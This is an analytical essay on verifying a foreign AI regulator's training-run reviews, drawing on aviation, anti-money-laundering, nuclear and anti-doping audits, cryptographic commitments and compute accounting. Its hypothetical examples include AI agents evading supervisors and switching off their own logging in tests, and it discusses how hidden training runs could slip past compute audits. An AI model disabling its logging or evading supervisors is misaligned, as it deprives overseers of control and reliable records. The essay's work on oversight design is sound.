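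Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a scheme closer to the agreement considered here, because it starts from approval before training. National regulators would first require notice of large training runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually their own approval, without which a run should not go ahead. An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would harmonise these national systems and monitor states, companies and computing clusters, at first by checking published documents against the rules and later through remote monitoring and data-centre audits. Belfield regards the difference from Trager's scheme as a matter of degree. He expects the work to take a long time, since the IAEA did not agree its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

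Neither proposal explains in much detail how an auditor would tell whether a regulator actually reviews training before approving it. Trager and colleagues suggest judging a regulator by its results and point to aviation, shipping and finance, where states have audited each other's regulators for decades.

### Aviation

A country that lets a foreign airliner land relies on another state's regulator to have checked the aircraft, the airline and the crew. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited these regulators since 1999. According to ICAO, by January 2025 it had audited 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

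Auditors work through a list of standard questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. If a state cannot produce enough evidence that it complies, they mark the question "not satisfactory". The mark stays until the state has fixed the problem and ICAO has verified the evidence. The score is simple:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

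Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of a regulator's work. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the average scores of 159 states, in per cent:

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| 2. Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| 3. State bodies and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
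| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing, certification and approval | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

ICAO classes the last three elements as implementation. Their scores rose by an average of 3.7 points in ten years, while scores for the first five rose by 9.6. States have found it easier to write rules, set up offices and train staff than to put them to use. Within implementation, they are best at issuing licences and approvals and worst at getting faults corrected. State B's 40 approvals are evidence of the easiest of these tasks. State A would learn more from a list of the problems the regulator found and what the developers then changed.

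ICAO can check some corrections without visiting, mainly those involving laws, regulations, policies and procedures. Its experts have to check the rest on site. State A should expect the same limit if State B offers to send documents instead of receiving inspectors.

A single score can also mislead. Asian Aviation's *CAAT* reports that in January 2015 auditors in Thailand found 33 "significant safety concerns" and gave the country a score of 33.53%. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, ICAO uses that term when a state's oversight is too weak to ensure that its industry follows the standards, even if no particular airline is unsafe. ICAO gave Thailand a public red flag and removed the flag in 2017, when the score was still 41.11%. Thailand had sensibly fixed the most serious faults first, but anyone who looked only at the flag would have overestimated the regulator. In 2022 the score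 fell from 66.08% to 61.60% because ICAO had changed its questions.

A good result also may not last. In repeat audits over ten years, regulators scored higher than before in 50 cases, by 21 points on average, and lower in 39, by an average of 15 points. Some of the regulators whose scores fell probably got worse, though different auditors or questions may account for some of the changes. Either way, a certificate for State B's regulator would need an early expiry date because AI changes so fast.

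States also have plenty of time to prepare, because they learn in June which audits ICAO plans for the following year and can ask for a delay. Between 2022 and 2024 they postponed ten activities in the safety programme and 34 in a parallel aviation security programme, as ICAO (2025) complained to its member states. Over the same period, the safety auditors identified eleven new significant concerns. At the end of 2024, nine concerns remained unresolved in six states, including Russia.

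Flying has become much safer since the audits began, with fewer fatal accidents despite more traffic. ICAO gives its audit programme part of the credit, along with better technology and other safety measures, but its figures cannot show how much each contributed.

Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also assessed foreign regulators itself, using the same eight elements as ICAO, and it publishes the list of ratings. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* defines Category 1 as regulators that license and oversee airlines to ICAO standards, and Category 2 as those that do not. When Israel was in Category 2, its airlines could keep their existing flights to the US but could not add new ones, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*. The FAA put Costa Rica, which had held Category 1 since 1996, under the same restriction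 after a new assessment in October 2018, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

This is a useful precedent for State A because it shows one state auditing another's regulator without waiting for an international organisation. Trager and colleagues suggest that leading AI states could copy it where they know something about safety that they don't want to share. But the FAA has had trouble deciding how much warning to give. In 2022 it introduced informal talks that let a regulator at risk of a downgrade fix its problems first. According to Aviation Week, it suspended the policy two years later, saying that the people affected found it unclear. Such a warning also gives a dishonest regulator time to put its records in order without fixing the problems.

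### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was among the regulators that other countries trusted most. When it certified a new Boeing, they usually did some of their own checks but relied heavily on its work. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the European Union's did so a day later. The FAA at first insisted that it had no basis to ground the aircraft, then did so on 13 March.

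In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, so nobody there had assessed the system as a whole. In 2020 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development and had not sent the FAA any certification documents that detailed the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, as American law allowed, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised some 1,500 of them.

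The FAA had experience, the legal power to refuse certification, and extensive records. A foreign auditor who checked documents at random might have found each of them in order. She would have done better to ask who at the FAA could explain MCAS from beginning to end, and when that person had learned of the last big change. The same questions would work in State B. If a developer gave its AI agents more freedom after the regulator had started its review, an inspector could ask the regulator to name an official who knew what the final version allowed.

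States score highest in ICAO's audits on airworthiness, the area in which the FAA failed, with an average of 82.5%. That average is weak evidence about the FAA itself. But most regulators can show that they have a procedure for certifying aircraft, and showing that they applied it well to one difficult design is much harder in an audit of procedures.

The other authorities then stopped deferring to the FAA. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly in November 2020, but the European regulator waited until January 2021, after its own test flights, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. The authorities could do this because their engineers were able to repeat parts of the FAA's work. State A would need the same ability before relying on State B's regulator, since otherwise it could not do its own checks when it stopped trusting that regulator.

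### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, grades countries separately on their laws and on how well they work in practice. A country can therefore have every law it needs and still get a low grade for results. A team of FATF staff and officials from several member states first compares the country's laws with 40 recommendations. The team then visits for about two weeks, interviews supervisors, police, prosecutors and banks, and grades the country on 11 "immediate outcomes". One of these is whether supervisors actually supervise banks and pay more attention to the riskier ones.

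The two sets of grades differ widely. In a 2022 review of its own results, FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. About half had adequate laws to prevent criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies, but fewer than one in ten got effective results, so an auditor who read only the laws would have been far too optimistic.

To grade an outcome, the team asks how many banks the supervisor inspected, which faults it found, what penalties it imposed and what the banks did differently afterwards. This approach would help State A with its biggest puzzle, which is that State B's regulator approved 40 applications and refused none. If the regulator had really questioned the developers, some of them would have redesigned an experiment, accepted an expensive condition or dropped part of a plan. The regulator could show these changes by giving State A the first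 and final versions of each application. If all 40 were approved unchanged, State A would have good reason to suspect rubber-stamping.

The method is weak in that the country being assessed supplies most of the statistics, chooses many of the examples and knows when the visitors are coming. A supervisor could impose a few fines the year before to appear strict. State B's regulator could similarly agree with a developer to put some faults in the first draft and then remove them, so that its review appears to work. FATF's teams can compare the supervisor's account with those of many banks, but State A might have only four or five developers to ask, all of whom depend on the regulator for permission.

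Trager and colleagues want the organisation they propose to judge outcomes in the same way. For AI-driven training, it might check whether the regulator finds training runs that nobody submitted for review, whether its objections change what developers do, and whether developers obey its refusals.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

In June 2007, at Japan's invitation, the IAEA sent a team of senior regulators from other countries to spend about a week reviewing Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. The reviewers compared the agency with international standards and concluded that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety. Although the agency belonged to the same ministry as the office that promoted nuclear power, the reviewers judged it "effectively independent" of that office and suggested that the law could make this clearer. The reviewers also recommended that Japan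 clarify the division of work between the agency and a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission.

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which could demand documents and interviewed more than a thousand people. In 2012 the commission called the disaster man-made and described a regulator that served the industry it was supposed to control. It found that both the regulator and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The regulator had not made the owner address this risk. Years earlier, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of power, and had asked the power companies to write the justification.

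When the foreign reviewers arrived in 2007, the regulator already knew about the danger. Their task was to review laws, responsibilities and procedures, not to judge whether a particular plant was safe. On paper, the regulator was separate enough from the promoters of nuclear power. To see that it was not independent in practice, the reviewers would have had to pick a serious warning and trace what officials did with it. They might also have asked who wrote the regulator's reasons, because when a company drafts the argument for its own exemption, the regulator has little left to decide.

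Both tests would suit State B. An inspector could choose one alarming result, such as an AI agent that evaded its supervisors during a test, and follow it through emails and drafts to the decision. She could also compare the wording of the regulator's analysis with the developer's. This would take more than a week and perhaps require resident inspectors or a proper audit of files, and State B would have to let her choose the result. Japan had invited the 2007 mission, and its reviewers were fellow regulators whose own agencies might expect a similar visit, so they may have been reluctant to embarrass their hosts.

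### The Moscow laboratory

Japan's regulator was weak, but Russia's anti-doping body took part in the fraud. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules, and national agencies and accredited laboratories do most of the testing. WADA checks these laboratories partly by sending them disguised samples to see whether they find the drugs. It had accredited the Moscow laboratory, whose staff also ran the testing at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA's independent observers at those Games praised the testing.

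Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, had been warning WADA since 2010, but WADA had little power to investigate at the time. He and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, eventually took their evidence to the German broadcaster ARD, which aired it in December 2014. In November 2015, a commission set up by WADA reported that the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had destroyed 1,417 samples shortly before WADA's inspectors arrived, although WADA had told him to keep them. Rodchenkov moved to the United States and described the rest of the scheme.

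Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA asked to investigate, confirmed much of his account in 2016. When the Moscow laboratory found a banned drug, it told the sports ministry before recording the result. A deputy minister decided which athletes to protect, and the laboratory reported their samples as clean. At Sochi, laboratory staff passed bottles at night through a hole in the wall to the security service, which opened the supposedly tamper-proof caps so that staff could replace the urine.

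The chemists in Moscow did analyse the samples, often well, so tests of their competence could not expose the fraud. The hardest failure for State A to detect is similar. Reviewers do honest work and a minister then decides the result, which happened so regularly in Russia that it became a procedure.

McLaren's experts found scratches inside the bottle caps and salt levels that no human body would produce. Review files have no such physical traces, so the laboratory's database is a closer parallel. In 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of it. In 2019 Russia handed over the official version, as it had promised when WADA readmitted its anti-doping agency. Investigators compared the two and found that somebody had deleted and altered results. Cryptographic commitments from State B's regulator would let State A detect such changes without a whistleblower, provided the regulator made them before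 any official could interfere.

None of the three failures came to light through a routine audit. Two crashes exposed the FAA's, a tsunami exposed the Japanese agency's, and a married couple working with a television station exposed the Moscow laboratory's. These cases are notorious, and audits that catch a weak regulator, as ICAO's did in Thailand, get less attention. But Thailand's regulator lacked capacity, and visitors can usually see a shortage of staff, rules or training. The other three failures were harder to see because the FAA looked capable, Japan's agency looked independent and the Moscow laboratory looked honest. State A would be unwise to rely on an audit of the regulator alone, particularly if the first sign of failure could be a dangerous model.

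### Market access and the great powers

The threat of exclusion is serious for most countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that when FATF puts a country on its "grey list" for weak controls, capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are more likely to achieve their aims. Thailand had strong reasons to repair its regulator because its airlines needed to fly abroad.

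The main objection to certification is that this threat has little force against a leading AI power. Many countries use American or Chinese AI, and a government that banned either would hurt its own companies. Import bans also work poorly on a model that never leaves the developer's laboratory. Trager and colleagues would extend the ban to any product that such a model had helped to develop, but a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car or a medicine which AI was used to design it.

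Withholding chips may be more effective, because they go out of date quickly and a developer that cannot buy the next generation falls behind. Belfield's scheme relies on this, and would bar states without a certified system of regulation from importing large numbers of advanced chips. But the US already restricts China's access to such chips, so it cannot threaten to withhold the ones it already refuses to sell. Belfield replies that certification would at least give China a way to get the restrictions relaxed. Even so, he thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely at first, because of Chinese anger at the export controls, fears of Chinese espionage and the general hostility between the two countries.

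Experience elsewhere supports the objection. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members have not agreed to blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. The 737 MAX is a partial exception, since foreign regulators badly damaged Boeing, a leading American company, by grounding the aircraft. They could do so because airliners have to land in other countries. Trager and colleagues recognise the wider problem. The great powers agreed on nuclear inspections largely because they all wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. Their interests differ on AI, and each might use an inspection to study its rival's companies.

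Two leading powers could instead make their checks reciprocal. State A would give State B's inspectors the same access to its regulator that it demanded for its own inspectors. If State B refused access or approved dangerous training runs, State A would withdraw that access and could stop restraining its own developers. State B would then lose the assurance that made the deal worth having, and no third country would need to ban anything.

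The US and Russia used similar reciprocal inspections for nuclear weapons. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. These stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Reciprocity works while both sides want the underlying agreement. If one side stops wanting it, reciprocity gives the other no way to persuade it to continue. Market exclusion is meant to provide one.

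Reciprocity has other advantages. Both powers would have staff who understand large training runs, and each would hesitate to demand access that it was unwilling to grant. But the same access rights could expose one state more than the other. If State A's developers are a year ahead, State B would learn more of value from ten of State A's review files than State A would from ten of State B's. State A might then insist on narrower access for both, and so learn too little about State B's regulator.

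If both governments want their developers to move fast, each might also accept the other's thin reviews in exchange for the same leniency. This is less likely between the US and China than among allies, because rivals have more reason to look for faults, but other countries would still want protection against it. Adding experts from a third state to the inspection teams would make a quiet bargain harder to keep. FATF already mixes nationalities in its own teams.

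The two approaches can also work together. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the certification plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the system and use trade to draw in the rest. If State A and State B checked each other's regulators and sold chips only to certified states, a smaller country that wanted to train large models would have to convince both that its regulator could refuse a training run.

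## What the host state should declare about each review

FATF's teams and WADA's investigators both tested an official account by comparing it with another source. State A can't do the same until State B's regulator gives an account to test. "Forty reviews, forty approvals" is not detailed enough, because hardly anything State A might discover would contradict it. A useful declaration contains many specific statements, each of which could turn out to be false.

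### Correct and complete

For its first twenty years of inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Inspectors visited declared sites and measured the declared material. The standard agreement's drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state reported, but inspectors seldom looked further. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. Member states then confirmed that the agency also had to check whether declarations were complete, which the IAEA (2013) describes as both its right and its obligation.

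The IAEA's glossary (2022) lists what inspectors try to detect in these states: diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. State B's equivalents would be a declared run that differs from its description, a secret run in a declared data centre, and a run in a data centre that State A doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules in much the same way.

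In its declaration, State B might also omit whole applications, such as those that developers withdrew, or papers from a file, such as a memo from an analyst who disagreed.

Checking what a state did declare can reveal that something is missing. In the early 1990s the IAEA found that North Korea's declarations did not match its inspectors' findings, so it came to doubt that the declarations were complete and asked to see two more sites. North Korea did not give access, and in 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. The more detail State B declares, the more chances State A has to notice a similar mismatch. But according to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, inspectors can't effectively check whether declarations are complete unless the state cooperates closely.

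### The contents of a declaration

For each run, State B should name the developer and the data centre, and give the planned compute in FLOP. It should describe the part AI systems play in the run, which tests the regulator required, who reviewed the evidence and for how long, and what questions they sent the developer. It should also state the decision, the reasons for it, any conditions, and any later changes to the run.

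The entry on AI systems needs the most care, because "AI-assisted" could describe almost any project. It should identify the model that directs the work, give the number of people who supervise it, and list what the model may do without a person's consent, such as start an experiment, change the training code or alter the software that monitors it.

State B should declare withdrawn and refused applications on the same form. An honest State B would gain from including them, because they could show that its regulator had stopped dangerous plans.

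The start of an application is less obvious, because informal talks may come first. The agreement could require the regulator to open a numbered entry at the first written exchange about a particular run, and to close every entry as approved, refused or withdrawn. If the declaration then skips entry 32, State A can ask about it. Officials could still hold early discussions only by telephone, and State A would have to rely on interviews to discover them.

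Declaring reviewers' names would create a security risk, because State A's intelligence service could use them to try to recruit the few officials who have read every developer's secrets. State B could instead keep the names sealed and give each reviewer a permanent code number, so that State A could still add up the hours each person claims to have worked.

### Committing to a file without showing it

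State B will not want to hand over the file of reasons and test results for every run. It can instead publish a cryptographic commitment to each file when the regulator makes its decision, and show State A the file later if State A asks.

To make one, it runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure whose output is a short string, often of 256 bits. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the standard definition of a commitment, which takes a message m and a random number ρ. With a hash function H, State B could compute

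C = H(ρ, m)

and publish C. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that C reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that State B cannot feasibly find a different message that fits the same C. The random number is there for the sake of hiding. If State B hashed only the word "approved" or "refused", State A could hash both words itself and see which one matched.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) note in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that finding two messages with the same n-bit hash by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts. For 256 bits, that is 3.4e38. Even if each attempt took only one operation, all of State B's declared chips running at their peak would need about 54 billion years. A flaw in the hash function is a more realistic danger. Researchers have produced two different PDFs with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function.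 Each state could therefore choose a function it trusts, and the states could combine the two functions so that the commitment stays binding if either one is sound.

Philippe and his co-authors designed their scheme for North Korea, which would not want to give the United States a list of targets at the start of disarmament talks. North Korea could commit to a complete declaration and then open it one site at a time. The scheme uses a Merkle tree, in which the state hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To open an entry, it supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. A State B declaration with sixteen entries would have four levels, so the regulator could open "questions sent back" by supplying that entry, its random number and four hashes. State A would learn nothing about the developer's methods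 from the other fifteen entries.

State A can also send a fresh random number that State B has to include in the commitment, which shows that State B made it after the number arrived.

The North Korean scheme also lays a grid of 151,200 points over the map, and for each point the state commits either to a site or to there being none. If the Americans suspected a valley, North Korea would have to reveal its entry for that point, and an undeclared site there would prove that it had lied. State B could usefully do the same with a calendar. For each week at each declared data centre, it would commit either to the ID number of the covered run in progress or to there being none. Thirty data centres would need 1,560 entries a year. If State A heard that something large had run at one site in March, it could ask State B to reveal the entries for those weeks.

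A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the file after the commitment. The hash will match even if staff invented the analysis, or somebody removed an objection, before the file was hashed.

State B also has to keep the file. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, assumes that the inspected party retains its evidence and that the inspectors choose what to examine only after receiving the commitments. State A and State B would need to write both requirements into their agreement and treat a lost file as a refusal to open it.

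Even a perfect system of commitments depends on the accuracy of the underlying records. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose such a system for the American and Russian arsenals and argue that the two countries' warhead databases are accurate because each country needs them. A military that loses track of its warheads risks theft, and one that keeps a second, false set of records risks exposure by foreign intelligence. State B has no comparable need for its regulator's analysis, so nothing there would stop working if the analysis were made up.

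The developer's own logs are more like the warhead databases, because its engineers need to know what they ran. State B's declaration should therefore include hashes that the developer's machines made during training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that does this for a single training job. The training system records hashes of the data and the finished model and signs the record, so a verifier can check whether a file matches it.

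### The same run, declared twice

Suppose application number 27 is for a run of 3.5e25 FLOP on 20,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, these chips together perform 8e18 FLOP per second, so the run takes about 51 days. AI agents will write most of the code and propose the experiments.

In the developer's tests, the agents switched off part of their own logging in 4 of 200 trials. The developer changed their permissions and repeated the test 50 times without a failure. A careless reviewer accepts this result, but a careful one notices that it is weak evidence, because a system that still failed 2% of the time would pass all 50 trials with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. She asks for 200 trials, which such a system would pass less than 2% of the time, and the developer runs them without a failure.

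| Entry | Genuine review | Perfunctory review | Cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and site | Developer X, northern data centre | Same | High if chip records are available |
| Planned compute | 3.5e25 FLOP | Same | High if chip records are available |
| Part AI systems play | Named model directs 500 agents; a person approves each batch of experiments; agents cannot edit logs | "AI-assisted, with human supervision" | Low |
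| Tests required | Logging test: 4 failures in 200, then none in 200 after repair | Logging test: passed | Moderate; the developer's logs must match |
| Reviewers and time | Three reviewers, 410 hours | Three reviewers, 400 hours | Almost nothing |
| Questions sent back | 23 in three rounds; nine changed the application | Four, all about missing forms | High if the developer's copies must match |
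| Decision | Approved with conditions | Same | Nothing |
| Reasons | Why 200 trials are enough, and one reviewer's remaining doubt | The developer's own conclusion, reworded | Low on paper, higher in an interview |
| Conditions | Stop at 1e25 and 2e25 FLOP and repeat the logging test | Follow the developer's safety policy | High; the chips have to stop |
| Later changes | Day 31: agents increased to 1,000 after a new test | None | Nothing, if left blank |

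Hours are the easiest entry to fake, but State A can check the total. If State B's regulator has six technical staff who each work 1,700 hours a year, they have 10,200 hours for 40 reviews, an average of 255 each. A figure of 410 hours is plausible for one review, but 40 reviews of that length would take 16,400 hours, more than the staff could have worked.

The questions would be easy to write, but it is harder to fake what should have followed, including the developer's replies, a revised application, and 200 trials run between the question's arrival and the regulator's decision. The conditions also leave evidence outside the regulator's office. At 8e18 FLOP per second, the run reaches 1e25 FLOP after about two weeks and 2e25 after about four, so the chips should go idle at both points.

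A developer cooperating in the deception could stage all of this. But it would still have to run the trials and stop the chips, so a staged review would take almost as much work as an honest one. State B might still stage a review for a run it was unwilling to refuse.

State A should not complain about every short file, because a modest run by a developer with a good record may need only five questions.

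### Plans, records and signatures

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check that nobody is conducting banned AI research. It addresses a halt to such research rather than a regulator that licenses it, but three of its mechanisms would produce records that State B could declare. In an informal ranking of twelve measures for known AI organisations, Scher places signed attestations sixth, advance registration seventh and record-keeping tenth, all below automated code review and resident auditors.

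Advance registration requires developers to submit research plans before they begin. American universities already do this for research on human subjects, and drug companies do it for clinical trials. Scher expects it mainly to prevent accidental violations. Also, a developer caught running an unregistered project can hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. The weakness of registration is that research is hard to predict. This is a bigger problem when AI agents choose the next experiment, since an honest plan might be out of date within days. State B could instead register the limits on what the agents may choose, which a developer can know beforehand.

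Under record-keeping with disclosure on request, a developer keeps meeting notes, code changes and logs of chip activity, and gives inspectors the parts they ask for. Scher thinks this would be easier for developers to accept than resident auditors but would provide weaker evidence. He suggests comparing the records with things an outsider can verify, such as product releases. If a successor model is never released, inspectors would have to use the chips' own records instead.

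For attestations, five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that their organisation is doing no banned research and plans none. Scher calls this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's financial reports each quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements.

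Sarbanes-Oxley relies on prosecutors who want to catch people who sign false statements. State A could not prosecute anyone, and State B's prosecutors work for State B's government. If a minister in that government had ordered the approval, an official might have less to fear from them for signing a false statement than for refusing to sign.

Attestations are still worth having because almost nothing else in the declaration addresses an order from above. Reviewers could sign a statement that they read the test results before the decision and that nobody outside the review told them what to conclude. If each of five people had a 20% chance of refusing to sign a lie, independently of the others, at least one would refuse about 67% of the time. State B would pick the five people most willing to sign, so State A should choose the signatories from the list of code numbers. State A could also interview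 the signatories. Scher adds that teaching researchers the rules and showing them how to report violations would make attestations stronger.

### Runs that change and training that never stops

A single approval suits a single training run with a fixed plan, but developers restart runs, add data halfway through, and keep training models after people start using them. AI agents working around the clock could revise a plan faster than an official could read it.

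Perry and Zhukov's scheme for warheads suits this kind of history. Each warhead has a "passport", and whenever somebody moves, services or dismantles it, its owner adds an entry that contains the hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry would break every later link. State B could keep a passport for each model, starting with the first application and adding every restart, extension and new permission. Perry and Zhukov calculate that 10,000 entries a day for thirty years would take up only about 22 gigabytes. Their prototype can also prove that an entry obeys the treaty's rules without revealing the entry. Generating the proof takes about 33 minutes, and checking it takes a fraction of a second. This would work for a rule about compute, but not for a rule that reviewers must think hard enough, because nobody can write that as a formula.

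The agreement has to count compute across updates, or developers will divide their training into small pieces. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8e24 FLOP, below State B's threshold of 1e25, and then adds updates of 6e23 each. The fourth update takes the total past the threshold and should trigger a review.

After that, the states need a smaller limit for further training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, bans new training above 1e24 FLOP and caps further training of existing models at a tenth of that. The same ratio in State B would mean a new review for every additional 1e24 FLOP. But the 20,000 chips in application 27 perform that much training in about 35 hours. That developer alone would need about 250 reviews a year if it trained continuously, and a regulator with six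 technical staff would soon be approving them without real scrutiny.

The regulator would do better to approve limits for a fixed period. It might allow 90 days of training, up to 6e25 FLOP, with a closed list of permitted agent actions. The developer would add a passport entry for every 1e24 FLOP, and its permission to train would lapse when the 90 days ended unless the regulator renewed it after a full review. Training has to stop if the regulator does not act, because otherwise the regulator could approve a run by doing nothing.

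Some of the technology for this has only been proposed. *Training Witnesses* (2026) sketches a way to commit to every step of training, so that a verifier could link a later version of a model to the committed record. State A could then check that the model a developer is using in June descends from the one State B's regulator approved in March. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews proposals for chips that begin a training run only when every required party has signed cryptographically. It reports that no prototype exists and that nobody has settled what should happen when one party does not respond.

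Between renewals, certain events should require a new declaration:

- The developer wants to exceed the approved compute by more than a tenth.
- The AI agents gain a power that the approval did not list.
- A different model takes over the direction of the work.
- Part of the run moves to another site, or to rented chips abroad.
- A required test gives a worse result than the regulator relied on, or the developer replaces the test.
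- An agent acts outside its permissions, even if it does no harm.
- The developer begins to use the unfinished model to train another one.

A change in which model directs the training may be the easiest to overlook, because the site, the compute and the staff stay the same. A developer could even put the half-trained successor in charge of the rest of its own training, when the regulator had tested only its predecessor. The regulator would then be in the same position as the FAA after the late change to MCAS.

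The developer is initially responsible for reporting these events, and it has a reason not to notice them. Machines can record some of them automatically. For example, replacing the directing model changes its hash, and the data centre's logs should show the date. Whether a test result is "worse" is easier to dispute, so the regulator should write down in its original reasons which result would change its mind.

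## Matching training runs to approvals by compute accounting

State B's regulator and developers write the declaration, and both may want to mislead State A. The chips provide separate evidence, because a chip used for a secret training run can't do other work at the same time. In compute accounting, State A therefore estimates how much computation State B's chips could have done in a year, subtracts the work that State B declares, and asks about the rest.

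Baker and colleagues build their framework on compute accounting because AI chips have few uses outside AI and a large training run needs thousands of them. They also considered tracking the electricity, data and algorithms that AI developers need, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space for anyone to find.

### State B's year

The capacity of a set of chips is a simple product:

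capacity = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. They fall short because they wait for data, break down or have nothing to do. With 200,000 H100-equivalents, 40% utilisation and a year of 31.5 million seconds, State B has

200,000 × 1e15 × 0.40 × 3.15e7 ≈ 2.5e27 FLOP

State B declares three uses of its compute. The 40 approved training runs took 1.4e27 FLOP, an average of 3.5e25 each. Inference (running finished models) took 0.7e27, and experiments too small to need a review took 0.3e27. Subtracting all three leaves about 1.2e26 FLOP, or twelve times the threshold for review.

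But State A only has an estimate of the utilisation, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| | 35% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 45% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2.21e27 | 2.52e27 | 2.84e27 |
| Declared uses | 2.40e27 | 2.40e27 | 2.40e27 |
| Remainder | −1.9e26 | 1.2e26 | 4.4e26 |
| Runs of 1e25 FLOP that would fit | None | 12 | 44 |

If average utilisation was 35%, State B has declared more work than its chips could do, so someone has overstated a figure. If it was 45%, State B could have hidden more runs than its regulator reviewed. Each percentage point is equivalent to about six covered runs, so State A would have to know average utilisation to within 0.16 of a percentage point to rule out even one hidden run. Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. One per cent of State B's capacity is 2.5e25 FLOP,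 enough for two covered runs.

The peak speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The H100 figure used here is for 16-bit arithmetic, but the chip is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, which developers have begun to use for part of training. The two states would have to agree how to count 8-bit operations, because the choice could double State B's calculated capacity.

A remainder of 1.2e26 FLOP is therefore poor evidence of cheating, because crashed runs and idle chips would leave an honest State B with a remainder too. A developer can also exaggerate its declared work to cover a secret run, so a remainder of zero would be poor evidence of honesty.

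### Unaccounted-for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, which they have to measure because they can't count it. They calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the expected and measured amounts of nuclear material is almost never zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel each year with a standard error of 1%, which the IAEA expects for this kind of plant, the error is 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the theft must be at least 3.3 standard errors, or about 260 kg. In 2003, Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant had about 206 kg less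 plutonium than expected after 25 years of operation. The government attributed the gap mainly to waste, radioactive decay and errors in the original estimates.

By the same calculation, if the estimate of State B's utilisation has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, State A could reliably detect hidden training only above about 5.2e26 FLOP, which is enough for 52 runs at the threshold.

Nuclear inspectors supplement the annual balance with seals, cameras, and more frequent balances for smaller parts of the plant. State A could do the same. A covered run of 1e25 FLOP is only 0.4% of State B's annual capacity, but it is nearly half of what a data centre with 20,000 chips can do in a month. To hide the run from monthly accounts for each site, a developer would have to spread it thinly over many sites and months, which would slow the training and involve more people who might reveal it.

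### Counting the chips

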